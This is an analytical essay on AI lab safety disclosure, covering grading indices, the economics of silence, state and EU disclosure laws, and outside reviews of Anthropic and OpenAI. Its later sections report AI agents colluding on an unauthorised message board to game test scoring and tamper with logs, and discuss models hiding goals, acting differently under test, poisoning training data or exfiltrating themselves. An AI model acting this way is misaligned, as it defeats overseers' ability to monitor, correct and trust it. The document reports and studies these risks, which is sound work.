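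Mistral, which came last, objected for a different reason, saying that FLI's framework doesn't suit its way of developing AI, according to an AFP report that NDTV published as *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases models that anyone can download and modify. Its objection has some merit, because one indicator measures whether a company prevents users from removing safeguards through further training, and a developer can't do much about that once people have the weights. But this doesn't explain why Mistral has no published safety framework. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, said the institute contacted the company "many, many times" about the survey.

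FLI can reply that the panel looks at conduct as well as documents. Panellists thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Documents also help outsiders spot broken promises. The panel could criticise Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier pledges to pause only because the companies had published those pledges. SSI has never announced a stopping condition, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has weakened one.

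This reply justifies asking for documents, but it doesn't make the grades a measure of safety. A few indicators don't even measure openness. One is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by FLI, that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable. A company that publicly rejects the ban may lose marks even though it has been open about its position.

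### Why silence can reveal the worst

The panel's practice of lowering grades for missing information has some support in economic theory. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under certain conditions, buyers should assume the worst about a seller who says nothing.

To apply the argument to AI labs, suppose their safety plans have quality scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each lab knows its own score and can prove it without any drawback. Outsiders value a lab at its score if it proves it, and otherwise at the average score they expect from silent labs. Every lab wants outsiders to value it as highly as possible.

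If all the labs stayed silent, outsiders would estimate each lab's score at 50, so every lab above 50 would gain by proving its score. Once those labs have spoken, the silent ones must lie between 0 and 50, so outsiders estimate their scores at 25. Now every lab above 25 gains by speaking, and the average for silent labs drops to 12.5. Economists call this process "unravelling", and it continues until only a lab with a score of 0 has no reason to speak.

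The argument rests on strong assumptions: labs can prove their scores, disclosure has no downside for them, and outsiders know that each lab has a score to disclose. The last assumption may not have held for SSI in 2025, when it seems to have had no finished plan to score. If so, outsiders can infer less from its silence about the quality of its work, although the lack of a finished plan is not reassuring either.

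### What a cost of disclosure changes

In 1983 Robert Verrecchia, an accounting researcher, showed that when disclosure is costly, for instance because it helps competitors, a company discloses its news only if the news is good enough to be worth the cost.

Let c be the cost, measured on the same scale as quality. Suppose labs with scores below some threshold t stay silent. Their average score is t/2, so that is how outsiders value them. A lab exactly at the threshold gets t − c if it speaks and t/2 if it doesn't, and it must be indifferent between the two:

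t − c = t/2, so t = 2c.

Only labs with scores above 2c disclose.

| Cost of disclosure (c) | Labs that stay silent | Average score of silent labs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only a lab at 0 | 0 |
| 10 | Those below 20 | 10 |
| 30 | Those below 60 | 30 |
| 50 or more | All of them | 50 |

When c is 30, a lab with a score of 55 stays silent even though its plan is better than most, so an outsider who assumed the worst about it would be badly wrong. Silence is still evidence of a weaker plan, because silent labs average 30 and all labs average 50. That stops being true only when c is so high that even the best lab would stay silent.

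The four reasons for secrecy are all claims that c is large. A lab that tells outsiders to draw no conclusion from its silence is making a stronger claim, which in this example is that c is at least 50, half the difference between the scores of the worst and best possible plans. That may be true of training code, but if c is 2 for a stopping condition, only labs with scores below 4 should keep theirs secret. Outsiders can therefore reasonably draw different conclusions from a lab's silence about different layers of its plan.

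In the model, everyone knows c. In practice the lab estimates it, and a lab with a bad plan can claim that disclosure would be harmful as easily as a lab with a good one. Outsiders can roughly estimate c from what similar companies publish. Five of the nine companies in the Index have published safety frameworks, so publishing one probably isn't ruinous.

It also matters who would be harmed. Losing customers hurts the lab directly, so even a selfish lab would consider it. If the danger is that a terrorist or a reckless developer will use the information, most of the harm falls on other people, and the lab will consider that harm only as far as it cares about them. A lab that says it is silent for the public's sake is therefore asking outsiders to assume that it is public-spirited, which is part of what they want to find out.

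### Plans that nobody can check

Unravelling starts because a lab that scores 80 can prove its score. If labs could only state their scores, a lab that scored 20 would also claim 80, so outsiders would ignore the claims and the good labs would gain nothing by making them. Economists call such unverifiable claims "cheap talk". SSI's promise that its safety will always remain ahead of its capabilities is close to cheap talk.

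No lab can currently prove that its plan for superintelligence would work, since nobody has built the system the plan is meant to control. The Grossman and Milgrom argument therefore doesn't apply to whether a plan would work, and a lab's silence doesn't show that its plan is bad. For the same reason, silent labs' assurances are worth very little.

Outsiders can check much of a safety approach, though. They can confirm that a committee exists and has legal power to stop a project, compare a published stopping condition with what the lab later does, and sometimes repeat a test. The model is a reasonable guide for these parts.

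The argument for safety falls somewhere between the two. Readers can't prove that it is right, but they may find a mistake in it, so a lab that suspects its argument is weak has more to fear from publishing it than a lab that has tested its argument thoroughly. Publishing is therefore some evidence that a lab is confident in its argument. It may be only weak evidence that the argument is good, because Bostrom's point about self-deception suggests that some labs with bad arguments will also be confident.

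### How much silence should change a belief

An outsider can use Bayes' rule to work out how much silence should change their beliefs, without assuming the worst or ignoring it. The numbers here are invented.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a lab's plan is sound. They expect a lab with a sound plan to stay silent 60% of the time, because secrecy has real benefits, and a lab with an unsound plan to stay silent 90% of the time. If the lab is silent, the chance that its plan is sound is

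(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.30 / 0.75 = 40%.

In a hypothetical group of 100 such labs, 50 have sound plans, and 30 of those stay silent. The other 50 have unsound plans, and 45 of those stay silent. So 30 of the 75 silent labs (40%) have sound plans, compared with 20 of the 25 that publish (80%). Because an outsider would start at 50%, publishing raises their confidence in a lab's plan much more than silence lowers it in this example.

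If labs with sound and unsound plans are equally likely to stay silent, an outsider who starts at 50% that a lab's plan is sound should stay at 50% when the lab doesn't publish. Defenders of secrecy sometimes talk as if the two kinds of lab were obviously equally likely to stay silent. That would be true only if having a sound plan made a lab no more willing to publish, even though a lab with a sound plan has less embarrassment to avoid.

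The result depends on what other labs do. If 95% of labs with sound plans and 98% of the rest stay silent, silence lowers the estimated chance that a lab has a sound plan only to 49%. If 20% of labs with sound plans stay silent, compared with 90% of the rest, the estimate falls to 18%. Each lab that publishes therefore makes it harder for the others to say that their silence means nothing. Several explanations can also be true of the same silent organisation, as MIRI's donors found.

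A drop from 50% to 40% is modest, so critics go too far when they say that silence proves a lab has no plan. But the starting figure was already alarming. Nobody would board an aircraft with a 50% chance of landing safely, even if its manufacturer's silence were completely uninformative. A lab that wants people to accept it building superintelligence has to give them evidence that greatly raises the figure, and silence can't do that even when there is a good reason for it.

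### How people actually read silence

The theory assumes that outsiders are suspicious enough of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin tested this in a laboratory game played for money (*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, 2021). In each round, a sender learned a secret whole number from 1 to 5, and a receiver had to guess it. The sender could reveal the number or say nothing, but couldn't lie. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate.

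Revealing the number was free, so senders with a 5 should reveal it, which gives those with a 4 a reason to reveal theirs, and so on down to 2. A receiver who hears nothing should therefore guess 1, while one who ignores the silence would guess 3, the average of the five numbers.

Senders revealed high numbers and hid low ones, but they hid more than the theory predicts. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough and guessed too high when they heard nothing, so a sender with a 2, for example, gained by staying silent whenever the receiver would guess more than 2. Senders seem to have understood this, because those who expected high guesses hid more, and senders' expectations were accurate on average.

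Receivers did better with repeated feedback on how far off their guesses had been. People who judge superintelligence plans won't get repeated feedback, and may learn whether a plan was sound only once, when a lab builds the system. In a 2015 working paper, an earlier version of the study, Jin, Luca and Martin report that receivers also did better when shown how often senders disclosed each number. Nobody could compile those rates for safety plans, because nobody knows the plans' true quality.

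Players guessing small numbers for cash aren't much like regulators or journalists, whose jobs may make them more suspicious. Still, AI developers also disclose selectively. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes a survey of 30 leading AI agents. Developers shared plenty of information about what the agents could do, but had published formal safety and evaluation documents specific to the agent for only four of them. Some developers may have tested their agents and kept the results private, but a customer who assumes this about all 26 of the others is making the same mistake as the receivers.

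According to a VoxEU column on the experiment, policymakers should help customers understand "the sound of silence". An index can do some of this by clearly showing what each company has not disclosed. FLI's grades would be more useful if they separated a refusal to answer from a bad answer and showed how many companies had disclosed each missing item. Readers would then see that a missing whistleblowing policy is normal, since only two of the nine companies have published one, while a missing safety framework puts a company in the minority. FLI could add SSI to such a table without grading a plan that nobody has seen.

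## Disclosure laws in California, New York, Illinois and the EU

Companies could leave the Future of Life Institute's survey blank without breaking any law. But since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework. New York will do the same from January 2027 and Illinois from 2028. Under the European Union's rules, developers send most of the material to a regulator. In writing these laws, legislators had to decide which reasons for secrecy to accept, and for which documents.

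### Who has to publish in California

California's rules are in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. A company is a "frontier developer" if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. It is a "large frontier developer" if it also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including the revenue of any company that controls it or that it controls.

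Only large developers must publish a framework. It has to describe how the company approaches ten topics, such as the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of using models internally. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

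- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

When a frontier developer releases a model, it must also publish a transparency report. For most developers, the report covers only basic facts, such as the model's languages and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments and the results.

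The law sets no standard for how safe a model has to be. It "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they manage these risks, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). But a large developer must follow its own framework or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If it publishes a condition for stopping, it must follow that condition until it publishes a revision, with reasons. This makes published promises more credible, but also gives companies a reason to keep them vague. The penalty is small, at most 0.2% of annual revenue per violation for a company just above the threshold.

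### Which reasons for secrecy California accepts

SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents when "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. These grounds cover two of the four reasons for secrecy. The trade secret ground covers the competitive reason, and the public safety and security grounds cover most information hazards.

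Capability spillover isn't a listed ground for redaction, so a developer can't redact something just because other researchers would learn from it. It also can't redact a document to avoid embarrassment or to let its staff work undisturbed. But it could sometimes describe a method that speeds up AI research as a trade secret, or argue that the method affects national security.

A developer that redacts something must say what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. It must also keep the full version for five years. For example, a company might disclose that it filters questions about pathogens but remove the details of the filter, explaining that publishing them would help people get around it.

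It is less clear who would check whether a redaction was necessary. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let the attorney general ask for unredacted copies. SB 53 has no such clause, though a court might order a company to produce unredacted copies in a lawsuit.

The redaction rule also applies only to text that a company wrote and then removed. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework before the law took effect, and other large developers have to publish one too. If a company never states in its framework what would make it halt training, it has no redaction to explain. Readers have to look for missing topics as well as redactions.

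### What only the state sees

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The office must limit access to staff who need the information, and the public can't obtain these summaries through a records request. An earlier version of the bill would have made risk assessments of internal models public.

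The legislature justified this secrecy by saying that such reports might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold a description of an unrepaired weakness, but a weaker one to withhold every summary in full, since the same law lets developers redact dangerous details from the documents they publish. The arrangement resembles Apollo Research's proposal for targeted disclosure, except that officials get only summaries and SB 53 gives them no power to stop the internal use.

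Reports of "critical safety incidents" are confidential too. Every frontier developer must report an incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. From January 2027, the office will give the governor and legislature an annual report that combines and anonymises information about these incidents.

The definition of an incident is narrow because the legislature limited several categories to cases that cause actual harm. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models may not have qualified, since nobody is known to have been hurt and the damage was probably far below $1 billion. It could still have counted if the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its monitoring, in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. But the law excludes deception during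 tests designed to provoke it, and OpenAI could have argued that this exclusion applied.

### A lab with no revenue and no product

A lab could train very large models without earning any money or releasing anything. SSI is the obvious example, although it hasn't said how much computing power it uses for training.

A lab like this can cross the computing threshold quickly. With 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, it would reach 10^26 operations in about 290 days. With ten times as much computing power, roughly what SSI expected from its deal with Nvidia, it would take 29 days.

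The lab would then be a frontier developer but not a large one. Money from investors isn't revenue, so the lab could raise billions of dollars and still stay below the $500 million threshold. An investor's revenue would count only if the investor controlled the lab.

| Duty under SB 53 | Does it apply to this lab? |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | No, because it has no revenue |
| Send the state summaries of internal-use risks | No, because it has no revenue |
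| Give staff an anonymous way to report dangers internally | No, because it has no revenue |
| Publish a transparency report | Not until it releases a model |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes |
| Avoid false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes |
| Let safety staff report serious dangers without retaliation | Yes |

SB 53 does little to enforce the remaining duties. Its civil penalties apply only to large developers, so this lab faces no fine under the law for hiding an incident or misleading the public. Employees can sue over retaliation, but the law's special protections cover only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. In a lab of 20 people, it may be unclear which employees qualify.

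The ban on misleading statements also does little to prevent vague ones, such as SSI's promise that its safety will always remain ahead, and a lab that makes no claims can't violate the ban.

It is also unclear when private testing counts as deployment. A developer "deploys" a model by making it available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. If investors tried out an unreleased model, as some were rumoured to have done with SSI's, the lab could call that evaluation. If they used it for their daily work, the lab would find it harder to avoid publishing a transparency report.

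The exemption would outlast the lab's first release because the threshold depends on revenue in the previous calendar year. If the lab released a superintelligence in January 2028 and earned $10 billion from it that year, it would not have to publish a framework or a risk assessment until 2029. At release, it would have to publish its website address, a way to contact the lab, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

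### New York and Illinois

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defined large developers by computing power when the governor signed it in December 2025. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a 2026 amendment replaced that test with California's $500 million revenue threshold. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill had originally covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. That threshold could have covered a well-funded lab with no customers.

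New York is stricter than California in other ways. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and large ones must register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. According to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*, a large developer can't develop, deploy or run a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The developer may redact its framework on terms similar to California's.

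National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* says that large developers will also send the new office quarterly summaries of internal-use risks. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that the incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public won't see them. A lab without revenue would avoid registration, the framework and the quarterly summaries, but it would still have to report incidents if it worked in New York.

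Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026. It resembles the other two laws but also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they are complying. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the audits and the duty to publish a framework both start in January 2028, and some other duties start a year earlier. Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026) described the bill as requiring companies to publish a redacted version of the audit report, keep the full version, and send copies to the state.

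An audit partly solves the problem of unchecked redactions, because someone outside the company compares its claims with its records. But the auditor checks compliance with the law, so a developer with a weak framework could still pass. The framework and audit duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, the same threshold as in California and New York, so a lab like SSI would be exempt from both.

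### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has no revenue threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of the American figure. Regulators can also consider other evidence, such as test results or the number of business users, according to the committee's analysis of SB 53.

Most of what developers disclose under the Act goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The office can ask for technical documentation, and its officials must protect trade secrets. The main document developers must publish is a summary of their training content, which contains little about safety.

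The details on safety are in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories give the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model. The report must explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable and what conditions would make that reasoning fail. This is close to a safety case, and it requires more of the argument for safety than SB 53 does.

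Signatories publish only summaries of the framework and reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The EU therefore accepts much the same reasons for secrecy as California, but only for the public version, since the regulator gets the full argument.

The Act's duties apply to models that a developer places on the EU market, and they don't cover research, testing and development before that. The preamble also excludes a model that its developer uses only for internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A lab that uses an unreleased model only for its own research therefore probably has no duties under these rules, however powerful the model is. California, by contrast,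 requires large developers to report on internal use.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue threshold for a framework | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Who receives the full framework | Nobody automatically | Nobody automatically | The auditor can check it | AI Office, from signatories of the Code |
| Internal-use risk summaries | Sent to the state | Sent to the state | Sent to the state | No separate duty |
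| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 | No |

### Do any of these laws require a plan for superintelligence?

The laws in all four jurisdictions require procedures for managing specified risks from a developer's current and imminent models. None requires a developer to say whether it intends to build a superintelligent system or how it would keep one safe. California's closest provision requires a developer's framework to cover models that evade control or get around oversight during internal use. A company could comply by describing how it monitors today's models, even if it expected that monitoring to fail on a much more capable one.

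Of the five layers of a safety approach, SB 53 covers governance and test results best, though only in outline. It doesn't require a company to state its goal. The company must give thresholds and the safeguards that follow from them, but it doesn't have to name any result that would make it stop. The argument for safety may appear in a summary of a risk assessment, or not at all.

The grounds for redaction in SB 53 all protect particular details, and it would be hard to show that any of them covers a sentence about who can halt a training run. If a framework omits that sentence, the likely explanation is that the law didn't require it and the company chose not to include it.

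### The arguments over trade secrets and small companies

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, CCIA and TechNet, opposed SB 53 unless the legislature amended it. In a joint letter quoted in the committee's analysis, they argued that the bill should exempt trade secrets and security information from disclosure, rather than make companies publish a document and justify each redaction. They also worried that criminals or foreign governments might steal the internal-use summaries from the state.

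The worry about theft is reasonable, because a single government office holding reports from every leading developer would be an attractive target. That is a reason to keep the summaries short and store them securely. The objection to justifying redactions is weaker, because under the groups' proposal a reader couldn't tell whether a company had left out a dangerous detail or had nothing to report. The letter itself quotes a report by experts Newsom had convened, which said developers could publish general details about risks "without undermining security" but should take care with specific vulnerabilities. SB 53 takes roughly that approach.

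Anthropic, which supported the bill, answered the competitive argument in a letter to the committee. It said that the leading labs already published frameworks, but that without a law they might disclose less to compete. If every competitor has to publish the same kind of document, none of them loses much by it. This reply is weaker if the law doesn't cover every competitor, because a company below the revenue threshold can read everyone else's framework without publishing its own.

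The business groups objected to the revenue threshold and, unusually, wanted the law to cover more companies. They said coverage should depend on how risky a model is, and pointed to the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with a powerful model. Newsom's experts had also warned against thresholds based on developer size. The argument is sound, although the groups had an obvious interest in making it, since the law put most of its duties on their largest members.

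Supporters replied that smaller companies were less likely to build the most powerful models and shouldn't carry unnecessary burdens. That makes sense for a university spin-off that barely reaches the computing threshold, but not for a lab with billions of dollars from investors, which could easily afford to write a framework.

California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies might pose catastrophic risks in the future. By January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a large developer so that it applies to "well-resourced" ones. A test based on funds raised or spending on computing would identify such developers better than the current revenue test does, but the legislature would have to pass it.

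### Enforcement and federal pre-emption

Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalties in SB 53. In November 2026 The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* compared the three state laws without mentioning any fine under SB 53, which had been in force for more than ten months. That omission is weak evidence that no one had been fined, and the attorney general could be investigating in private. New York is preparing for enforcement more visibly. Its attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

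The White House has tried to stop states from regulating AI development. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The following March, the administration asked Congress for a national standard and said that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). Neither step repealed a state law.

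In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft bill that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. It would also have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a framework and undergo an audit every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would bar states from adding duties for developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the three state laws.

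On 19 November, Trahan proposed what she calls "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). She had not released the full text by the end of the month. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November, which makes a law that simply overrides the states less likely, though Trump can still veto a bill.

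Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, argued at a debate on 1 December that inconsistent state rules are especially expensive for small businesses. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) also quotes Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator who objected to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Schruers's point applies more to state AI rules in general than to these three laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use or build on someone else's model aren't frontier developers in New York. Few small businesses would therefore have to comply.

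For a lab without revenue, the wording of a federal threshold matters more than the dispute over the states' powers. The FRONTIER Act covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. If its disclosure duties applied to all of them, the act would require more of the lab than the state laws do. But if the duties applied only above the $500 million revenue threshold from the June draft, the lab could still train a superintelligence without publishing a safety framework.

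## Confidential review: outsiders who see what the public does not

The American laws let a developer redact its safety documents, and outside Illinois nobody automatically checks what it removed. In a confidential review, outsiders can check the removed material and report their conclusions. METR has reviewed Anthropic's safety documents repeatedly since 2025. Its experience suggests that outsiders can still oversee a company that withholds only technical details, but that this is harder when the company withholds most of the evidence.

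### The 2025 sabotage report

In October 2025 Anthropic assessed whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might act on their own in ways that later led to a catastrophe. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. They wrote the report as practice for duties Anthropic might later have under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

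The report is close to a safety case. It covers nine routes to disaster, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data or copying itself out of the company's computers. It makes three general claims against all nine: Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that lasted from one conversation to the next.

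According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers read the unredacted report, a draft critique of it by another team at Anthropic, sample data from tests of the model's behaviour, and the internal evidence that Opus 4 was below one of the company's capability thresholds. They also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions their conclusions would depend on, such as that nobody there knew of a reason to distrust the reasoning the model writes out before answering.

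That checklist exposed a mistake. If developers reward or penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that merely looks innocent. Anthropic first told METR that it had put a negligible amount of this pressure on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. A reader of the public version would have had little chance of catching the mistake, because the evidence was in Anthropic's training records.

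METR's own view was limited too. It couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much effective computing power had increased from one model to the next. It wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers to the checklist, but by the time it published it had interviewed only one, whose account was broadly consistent with the answers. So the review was a reasonable way to catch honest mistakes, but a company determined to deceive METR might well have succeeded.

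METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might pursue a bad goal almost by instinct, without writing anything about it. Anthropic had argued that the model couldn't hide its reasoning on complex tasks, but keeping quiet about a goal may be a simple task. The model might also behave well because it recognised a test, without saying so. METR thought Anthropic had been too confident on both points, though the model's limited abilities made both less worrying. METR also complained that Anthropic hadn't explained how hard it would be for a model to sabotage safety research or poison training data.

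An earlier draft of the review listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones. The published version lists three significant and nine minor, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them in the meantime.

### How METR judged the redactions

Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the company's redactions, which were fairly small. They covered how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how those models differ across generations, and how far its internal research had progressed. Anthropic cited misuse and commercial sensitivity. METR accepted both reasons and thought that publishing the details would have done little for transparency or safety.

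Only two redactions mattered to METR's conclusions: the estimate of effective computing power and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR thought it was right to withhold them but recommended that Anthropic summarise what was missing. Anthropic did, so readers know which conclusions rest on evidence they can't see.

All these redactions were in the technical layer of Anthropic's safety approach, and the company published nearly all of its argument for safety. This is good evidence against the claim that a lab can't publish the argument without giving away its methods. But the evidence is only about Opus 4, and much of the argument was that the model wasn't capable enough to be dangerous, which a lab can't say about a superintelligence.

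METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, so Anthropic reviewed the text before publication but made no changes. METR understood the review as a way to prevent leaks rather than to approve the conclusions, but that understanding was informal.

### Agreeing with a conclusion and rejecting the argument

METR's access varied over the next year. For its March 2026 review of a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

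In May, METR examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of employees who used the model. METR (2026) found that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to support much of a conclusion, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed only because other evidence had appeared since, including its own tests.

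A reviewer who could only approve or reject the report would have had to approve it, and the public would never have learned that its argument was weak. This matters for superintelligence because there will be no test results to make up for a weak argument before the system exists.

The next report came out in August. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their October review "relatively lightweight", since they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any of it, but did neither.

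Anthropic arranged this review voluntarily. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company's trust, which helps choose its directors, can request an external review of the August report but had not yet done so. Giving this power to someone other than the chief executive is sensible, but a review that depends on a request is weaker than an automatic one.

### When Anthropic redacted most of the evidence

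On 5 November METR published the results of an 11-week investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. On Anthropic's main index of benchmark scores, the rate had risen by a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would stop the acceleration.

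METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a warning that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. A table lists the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

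Readers can see the benchmark trend and the productivity gains that staff reported, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Judging whether progress will keep accelerating depends heavily on that analysis. METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

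Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster. This is the strongest use of the spillover argument in any of these reviews, because a list of the ways AI most speeds up research would help any competitor that read it. The 2025 redactions left most of the reasoning visible because those reviewers were asking whether a model was safe, whereas the 2026 reviewers were asking what makes research faster, which is itself capabilities information.

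Even so, the review gave the public important information about whether Anthropic's models had crossed the company's published early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR needed both the published threshold and the private evidence to say this. If Anthropic had kept the threshold secret, nobody outside could have held the company to it.

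### The Hugging Face investigation

Reviewers can also investigate after something has gone wrong. On 26 August 2026 OpenAI published a report on how its agents had broken into Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, published a separate report the same day.

Three outside investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), say in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked at OpenAI for a total of six days to form their own view of how the agents had reasoned and cooperated. They also say that OpenAI redacted no information important to their conclusions, apart from the redactions they note in the report.

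They found that about 1,200 agents, each supposedly isolated in its own test environment, had used an unauthorised message board. The agents had spent days working together on ways to make the test's scoring system accept cheating, and had tried to tamper with logs (Greenblatt, 2026). These findings shift attention from the security failure to the agents' conduct. A company can repair a hole in a test environment in days, but the repair doesn't change a model that is willing to cheat and hide the evidence. OpenAI could have reported the same facts, but readers have more reason to believe outsiders, whom the findings don't embarrass.

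OpenAI still set the boundaries, defining the incident as lasting from 7 to 13 July, though the outside report covers some earlier events. Six days is very short. The Decoder reports METR's view that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Investigators would examine whether particular training runs had taught the agents to misbehave and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would address the cause. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI still hadn't disclosed everything.

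In most countries, a government agency investigates air crashes without needing the airline's permission. METR and Redwood needed an invitation from OpenAI. The invitation probably got them access faster than a new law would have, but another company could refuse to invite reviewers.

### Embedded evaluators

More permanent arrangements might replace short visits. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

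A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work. Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious people and some was commercially sensitive. Instead, it said it would give evaluators deep access and let them publish evidence and conclusions.

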